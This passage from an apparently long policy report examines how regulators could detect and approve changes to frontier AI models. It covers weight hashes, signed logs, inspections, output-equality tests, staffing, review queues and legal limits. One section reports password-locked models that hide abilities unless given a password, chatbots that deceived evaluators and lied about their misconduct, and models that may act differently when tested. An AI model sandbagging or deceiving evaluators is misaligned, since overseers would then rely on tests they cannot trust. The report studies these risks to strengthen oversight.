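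Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a bank could prove that its credit scores came from the approved model without revealing the model. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

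Signed deployment logs would record when each change took effect. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes signing every change to a model's runtime policies, such as its filters, and storing it in a log that shows any later tampering. The log would prove who made each entry, but not that the entry was true or that the company logged every change.

A company could also run an unapproved copy on machines outside the scheme. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests having chips issue signed receipts for their work. An operator could add up a month's receipts to show what its chips had not done. This is the only record-based check in this section that could rule out secret internal use, provided the regulator knew about every chip the company owned or rented.

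### On-site inspection

Inspectors can calculate hashes directly on the servers, read the routing rules and look for models that only staff use. *Certified Safe* would set the frequency of inspections according to the model's risk. The main weakness of inspections is that they show only what the company is running that day, and an engineer can restore an approved system prompt in minutes. Inspectors should therefore compare what they find with the signed log. A last-minute correction would then either appear in the log or make the log differ from what is running.

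*Certified Safe* describes secret deployment as one of the most serious obstacles to its scheme. It says the problem is partly eased because a company must train an unapproved model before using it, and large training runs are fairly easy to detect. Detecting large runs helps little with updates, since a jailbreak repair may need very little training and a new prompt needs none.

### Statistical tests on outputs

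An auditor without access to the servers can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy, or with its own earlier answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to both and collected several answers to each, because a model's answers vary at random. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, their preferred test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

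average agreement within sample A + average agreement within sample B − 2 × average agreement between A and B.

If one model produced both samples, the result should be close to zero. Suppose answers agree at 12 positions on average within each sample but at only 9 between the samples. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the samples many times and see how often the result is at least 6.

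In trials with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, the addresses that software sends requests to, at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. A wrongly implemented setting can also cause a difference, so a difference doesn't prove deceit. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

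Later work found ways to defeat this test. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when only 20 percent of the answers came from a compressed model. Exact comparison had the opposite problem, flagging differences that probably came from hardware and software rather than from the model. Even with randomness turned off, commercial services' answers never fully matched those of a local copy.

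Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used more revealing data, the probabilities that some services return for each possible next token. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a cost of about 14 cents a year per endpoint. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through a large gateway returned probabilities, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, though a regulator could compel providers to answer.

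Researchers in 2026 have mostly tried to do as well with text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability, so that a tiny change in the weights can alter which one is more likely. They tried this on 131 endpoints at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods. *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged controls. The substitutions were all ones that would save a reseller money, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect light retraining.

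*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with partial substitution by looking for individual answers that would be odd for the claimed model. It is designed to ignore changes that shift all the answers together, such as a new default system prompt. *KBF* is also designed to ignore prompt changes. This makes sense for a customer checking whether a reseller is cheating, but a safety regulator may care about those changes and would need a separate test for them.

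Such changes seem to be common. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) checked 40 supposedly frozen models and found that only eight kept a stable answer length, after allowing for prompt length and whether the prompts were in English. Other shifts in what users asked might explain part of the change in answer length.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which audited unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify that a service is genuine, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. But a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, run daily, would wrongly flag an unchanged model three or four times a year, so an alarm should lead to a request for logs or an inspection before any penalty.

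Independent auditors also face a legal obstacle. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it by restricting competitive use. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest.

### Which of the five test updates each check would reveal

The table assumes that the company has not reported the change.

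| Test update | Hash of the weights | Signed log of the whole configuration | On-site inspection | Tests on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Yes, but not its purpose | Yes, if hardware makes the entries | Yes, if inspectors compare hashes | Probably, with a sensitive test |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Yes, but not the new skill | Yes, but not the new skill | Yes, including internal use | Probably, once customers have access |
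| 3. Web access and code execution | No | Yes, if it covers tools | Yes | Only if the auditor's requests can use the tools |
| 4. Publication of the weights | No, but it can identify the published file | Only if it records copying of the weights | Perhaps, if inspectors see the preparations | No |
| 5. New system prompt | No | Yes, if it covers prompts | Yes, if still in use that day | Sometimes |

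Publication is the least troubling gap in the table because everyone can see it, although by then it is too late to stop. To check the system prompt, the auditor must test the product that customers use. A company's chatbot and its programming interface can have different prompts, so testing one may miss a change to the other.

The hash changes after both the jailbreak repair and the cyber training, although a regulator would want to treat the two updates very differently. Once an identity check has detected a change, someone still has to test what the changed model does.

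### Volkswagen and models that recognize a test

Those tests can mislead as well. *Certified Safe* recounts that Volkswagen put "defeat devices" in 11 million diesel vehicles. The devices lowered emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The company gave regulators false or incomplete explanations for the discrepancy. In August 2015, an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the devices.

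An AI company could cheat in a similar way by recognizing an auditor's questions and sending them to the approved model while giving other customers a different one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed queries are easy to spot, so auditors should make theirs look like ordinary traffic. Secure hardware would also help if it covered every server.

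A hash check would not detect cheating built into the approved model. *Certified Safe* cites research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The regulator could test such a model, record its hash and later find the same hash on every server, while anyone with the password could use abilities missed by the tests. Similarly, the Volkswagen cars tested in the laboratory were the same product that people drove. If the company put the password in a system prompt, a log of prompts might reveal it.

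A language model might also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 experiment by Järviniemi and Hubinger in which ordinary chatbots sometimes deceived evaluators and lied about their own misconduct. The experiment doesn't measure how often current models recognize a test, and in the password research, people had deliberately trained the models to hide their abilities.

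Even an occasional tendency of this kind would weaken re-testing, because an update can change the tendency. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed before a repair, both in tests and in real use, and 2 in 1,000 succeed in tests afterwards. The repair may have worked, or the training may have taught the model to recognize prompts typical of testers, leaving the rate in real use at 10 in 1,000. Likewise, if the extra cyber training made the model more likely to hold back in tests, its score could stay flat while its skill rose.

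*Certified Safe* suggests not telling the company which experiments the regulator will repeat. The company would then find it harder to prepare, but the model might still detect that it is being tested. A better check would be to compare test results with a sample of real conversations from before and after the update, with users' personal details removed. If jailbreaks became five times rarer in tests but no rarer in real use, the regulator should distrust the test. Attackers may have changed their methods between the two samples, so the auditors should also replay some of the earlier real attacks word for word on the updated model.

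## The staff, time and legal powers each design needs

A regulator needs staff to re-test changed models, and the share of updates they would have to re-test differs with each design. A regulator that falls behind will either delay harmless changes for months or let dangerous ones through unexamined. Regulators also need legal powers that will survive a challenge in court.

### A year of updates at three developers

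Companies don't announce every change, so a count based on their release notes would be too low. The following estimate for three leading developers is therefore based on assumptions.

- Each developer releases new weights every two weeks, or 26 times a year. Four of these releases are major upgrades, roughly the pace at which Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The other 22 are repairs and routine retraining.
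- Each adds 12 tools or new forms of access a year, and edits its system prompt about 120 times.
- A major upgrade takes 40 person-weeks to review, for example eight people for five weeks. A new tool takes 10 person-weeks, a repair or routine retraining takes five, and a prompt edit takes one working day.
- Each reviewer spends 44 weeks a year on reviews.

The three developers would together make 3 × (26 + 12 + 120) = 474 updates a year. Reviewing them all would take

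12 × 40 + 36 × 10 + 66 × 5 + 360 × 0.2 = 1,242 person-weeks,

which is full-time work for about 28 people.

| Design | Updates that need consent each year | Reviewers | Power the design depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | None | None, but it needs inspectors | Inspecting the company and suspending its licence |
| Notice with a waiting period | None, though officials receive 474 notices | Depends on how many notices they examine | Objecting before release |
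| Approval of the weights file | 78 | About 18 | Refusing a new version |
| Approval of the model as offered | 474 | About 28 | Refusing any change |
| Graded changes, with consent for upgrades and tools | 48 | About 19 | Refusing serious changes and correcting a company's grading |
| Pre-agreed plan or delegation, with consent for upgrades only | 12 | About 11 | Auditing the rest and suspending the plan or delegation |

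Prompt edits make up three-quarters of the updates but only 6 percent of the review work. Exempting them would spare companies much waiting but hardly reduce the number of reviewers needed. A plan or delegation would save staff time, but auditing the changes that companies clear themselves would use up some of it. If officials checked a third of the other 102 changes to weights and tools, and each check took the usual staff time, they would need about five more reviewers.

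The least certain assumption is the 40 person-weeks for a major upgrade. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that running a benchmark isn't enough. Evaluators also have to experiment with the software around a model to find out what it can do at its best, and read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it failed because a question was faulty. If a full review took 120 person-weeks, the 12 upgrades alone would occupy 33 people.

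The estimate also leaves out the work of creating the tests. In IFP's budget for a well-equipped federal testing centre, developing evaluations and standards costs $24.6 million a year, while monitoring the field and running the evaluations costs $13.7 million. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads, that is roughly 70 people to develop the tests and standards and 39 to monitor the field and run the tests. IFP expects the tests to last many years before they need major updates, so staff can later move to other work. That seems optimistic, given how quickly frontier models outgrow their benchmarks.

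The staff a regulator needs depends as much on the number of companies as on the time per review. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator could manage with a small workforce because so few firms can afford to train a frontier model. But it also projects that the cost of training a model with the capabilities expected at 10^26 operations will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. A regulator covering every model with those capabilities could then have to supervise far more than three developers, while one covering only the largest models would leave some dangerous ones unexamined.

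### Why delay grows near full capacity

Twenty reviewers could handle about 50 cases a year if the cases were the mix of upgrades and tools in the graded design. That sounds like enough for the 48 that would arrive, but the wait would be very long. Suppose that updates arrive at random, the staff review one at a time in order, and the time each review takes varies randomly. The average time from submission to decision, in years, is then

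1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both numbers measured in reviews per year.

| Updates submitted each year | Calculation | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 / (50 − 48) = 1/2 year | About six months |
| 40 | 1 / (50 − 40) = 1/10 year | About 37 days |
| 12 | 1 / (50 − 12) = 1/38 year | About 10 days |

A review takes about a week on average, so at 48 submissions a year, nearly all of the six months is spent waiting. With spare capacity for two reviews a year, one difficult case or a few extra submissions will create a backlog that takes months to clear. If more than 50 submissions arrived each year, the backlog would keep growing until the regulator hired more people or reviewed less thoroughly.

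In this model, about one update in 20 takes more than three times the average time, so at 40 submissions a year some developers would wait over 110 days. Real submissions would probably cluster more than random ones, because companies often time their releases to answer a competitor's.

The ten-day figure for 12 submissions is too low, because those 12 would be the major upgrades, which take more work than the average case. At 40 person-weeks each, the same 20 reviewers could finish only 22 a year, and the average time would be 1/(22 − 12) of a year, or 37 days. Screening out the easy cases would still make the wait much shorter than six months.

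Jailbreak repairs shouldn't have to go through this queue. If the regulator insisted on approving them, it could review them first, which would add little to the wait for other updates as long as the repairs were quick to check. To qualify for this priority review, a repair would have to meet the same conditions as for immediate release under the drug model.

Setting a deadline doesn't give a regulator the capacity to meet it. If the law let an update go ahead whenever the regulator missed a 30-day deadline, an overloaded office would in effect approve updates without examining them. If the law kept the update off the market instead, the deadline would be of little use to the company.

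The 30-day access period in the June 2026 executive order and the 45 days in the Senate bill of that September look short compared with most government reviews, but long compared with the time a developer usually leads in AI capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index lasted a median of about seven weeks. Thirty days is about 60 percent of that, and 45 days is over 90 percent, so a developer that had to wait 45 days could lose its lead almost as soon as it released the model.

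That comparison overstates the harm in some cases. If every leading developer faced the same wait, their relative positions might not change. A company can also use the time to prepare its launch. The delay does more harm if a foreign competitor faces no wait, or if it comes from a queue, because a company can plan for a 30-day wait but not for one that could last one month or six.

### What existing agencies have

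CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is the nearest thing to an American AI regulator. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already does some of the work a licensing law would require, but it has no power to refuse a release.

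The American centre does this with very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which would put the British budget at around $80 million. IFP's figure for fiscal 2026 is about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund.

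Neither figure comes with a headcount, but under IFP's cost assumptions, $10 million would pay for roughly 22 people and $15 million for roughly 33, after allowances for overheads, outside contracts and computing. The graded design would need 19 full-time reviewers for three developers. That would leave about 3 people on the smaller budget, or 14 on the larger, to build tests, inspect companies and do the centre's present work.

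IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its current duties and $84 million to carry them all out. The larger sum would pay for about 185 people. Those duties don't include licensing, so a licensing agency would also need lawyers, inspectors and people to hear appeals. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's estimate for the minimal version. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year.

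| Body | Money or staff | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | $10 million a year | Voluntary testing of AI models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, inferred from ABC News' ratio | Testing and research, without licensing |
| FAA Aircraft Certification Service | More than 1,400 staff | Aircraft, engines and propellers |
| FDA medical product safety | $4.6 billion in 2024, of which $2.4 billion came from fees | About 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities |

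The aviation and drug figures come from *Certified Safe*. An AI regulator wouldn't need anything like the FDA's budget, because it would oversee far fewer products. But even with its resources, the FDA isn't quick by AI standards. Its review of Fibresolve's change plan, for example, took 130 days. Companies spend much of the time before an application on their own tests, and *Certified Safe* notes that clinical trials can take as long as a decade.

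Filling the posts will take more than money. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government, compared with about 9 percent of all doctorate holders. It also cites a survey in which people with AI doctorates ranked government below universities and companies for professional growth, colleagues and the freedom to choose research. The testing centre also requires staff to be US citizens and work in person, according to NIST's careers page. IFP's budget assumes a salary of $195,200 for a typical technical employee and higher pay for senior researchers, which requires special hiring authority.

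*Certified Safe* answers that a regulator would know things no single company does, because it sees confidential results from every developer. It suggests that the regulator could bring in academics for particular reviews and ask trusted developers to run automated tests, so that only senior officials would need rare expertise. Having developers run tests would save the most staff but make the regulator more dependent on the companies it is judging.

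The centre's leadership is another weakness. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Political control of a body that only gives advice mainly affects how far people trust the advice, but if the body had to approve every major update, the White House could repeatedly hold back a company it disliked.

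### Who would pay

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law and authorize its funding. An authorization permits spending, but Congress must still appropriate the money separately. IFP also wants a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support the centre's work. Such support would suit research and fellowships, but a body that decides on companies' updates should probably not depend on their donations.

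*Certified Safe* recommends user fees, which Congress generally ties to particular goals such as faster reviews at the FDA. If three developers shared an $84 million budget equally, each would pay $28 million a year, less than 3 percent of the $1 billion that *Certified Safe* expects a single frontier model to cost by 2027. But the regulator would then depend on each company for a third of its income.

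The fee structure would also affect decisions about updates. If the agency charged for each review, it would earn more by treating small changes as material, and companies would save money by not reporting them. A fixed annual fee based on a company's AI spending would avoid both problems. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to pay for their own independent assessors, which would move much of the cost off the federal budget.

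McKernon and colleagues propose a registry without licensing requirements, which would give the government much less work. Developers would report mostly information they already had and would update entries only for the most capable models in each family. The government would need few expert reviewers, but an update to a less capable model could go unreported even if it added a dangerous new capability.

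### The First Amendment

Opponents of licensing can argue that it is a prior restraint, meaning a government control on speech before it occurs. Courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed after the speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of how this argument would apply to AI. Mark is a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher works at MIRI, so they write from a side that wants strong controls, but they present the opposing arguments at length.

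Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to express ideas to each other. They think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions, so they advise legislators to assume a high level of protection.

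On that assumption, a licensing law would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if it has four safeguards. The standards for approval must be clear, decisions must be prompt, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Courts don't require these safeguards if a rule ignores the content of speech and only regulates its time, place or manner.

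Safety tests may not count as content-neutral. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon examines the content of its answers. Training a model to pass can also change what it says on unrelated subjects, so critics could call mandatory tests a form of censorship. If a court found a testing rule content-based, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

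Mark and Scher reply that this is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons. They are less confident that it could support limits based on the risk of humans losing control of AI, which some judges may find too speculative.

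They don't discuss repeated approval of updates, which would make each safeguard harder to satisfy. An average wait of six months is hard to call prompt, and a developer with 16 serious changes a year would face it repeatedly. A vague materiality test would let officials decide case by case when a company needs permission, discretion that the first safeguard is meant to prevent. The burden of proof is also a problem, because the aircraft and drug models require the applicant to prove safety. S. 5616's "presumption of approval" fits the case law better. A law could still require the developer to submit its test results, as long as the regulator had to justify a refusal in court.

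Requiring approval for the updates that matter least to safety probably carries the greatest legal risk. A system prompt is ordinary writing by company staff, and it might tell the model how to discuss an election. If officials had to approve every edit, they would be licensing text in advance. A court might accept control over a line that blocks help with pathogens, but it would have much less reason to accept it over the rest of the prompt. Separating locked parts from unlocked ones, as the constructed change plan does, would therefore help in court as well as save time.

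A government lawyer could also argue that refusing an update leaves the approved version on sale, so the developer and its users can still speak through it. That argument is good when the update makes only slight changes to a hosted model, but weaker when the new version can do things the old one can't or when a company wants to publish weights that nobody can yet download.

### Clear authority and slow rules

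Mark and Scher also object that an agency may lack the power to approve models at all. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has authority to license frontier models and that Congress would have to grant it.

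A new law should say what happens when a model changes. If it only required approval of a "model" and the agency decided that this included every later version, a company could sue, and a judge would interpret the word without deferring to the agency. Congress need not list every type of update, but it should authorize the agency to regulate changes and specify what kinds of risk justify doing so.

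Rulemaking is also slow. According to Mark and Scher, a White House office can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and review of the final version can take another 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the agency wants new information from companies, it may need separate clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. An agency that wrote its materiality threshold or list of tests into such a rule would need most of a year to change it.

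They want Congress to exempt AI approval from all three procedures. This would make the agency faster, but outsiders would lose chances to point out that a standard is vague or arbitrary, and a First Amendment challenge would target vague standards. A better compromise might be for the agency to set the materiality test through ordinary rulemaking but update individual tests quickly. Changes to one company's plan probably wouldn't need a general rule, because they concern a single applicant.

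The agency would still have to explain its choices, because a court can strike down a decision as arbitrary if it ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the evidence. If the agency approved one developer's cyber upgrade and refused a similar one from a competitor, it would need a record showing how the two upgrades differed. Reviewers would therefore have to write up their reasons, which would add work to each case.

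### Refusals, suspensions and hearings

A company could also object that the government revoked its licence without a fair procedure. Mark and Scher explain that this claim depends on whether the company was entitled to the licence. They cite a professor with a one-year contract who had no right to a hearing when his university didn't renew it. But a driver was entitled to a hearing before Georgia suspended his licence after an accident.

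A regulator could usually defend refusing a new version more easily than suspending one already in use, because the developer has permission for the existing version and has only applied for the next. Under a company-wide licence, the developer might be entitled to make updates until the licence ended, so the government would need a better procedure to stop one. A change plan that expires after six months would limit that entitlement, but the developer could probably demand a hearing if the regulator suspended the plan halfway through.

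In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as courts have allowed when officials seized diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. That power would suit an update that unexpectedly made a released model much better at attacking computer networks. It wouldn't justify routine suspensions without a hearing, so the regulator would need staff who could hear a company's case within days of an emergency order. Mark and Scher leave open whether the government might owe a developer compensation for money spent on a model it could no longer release.
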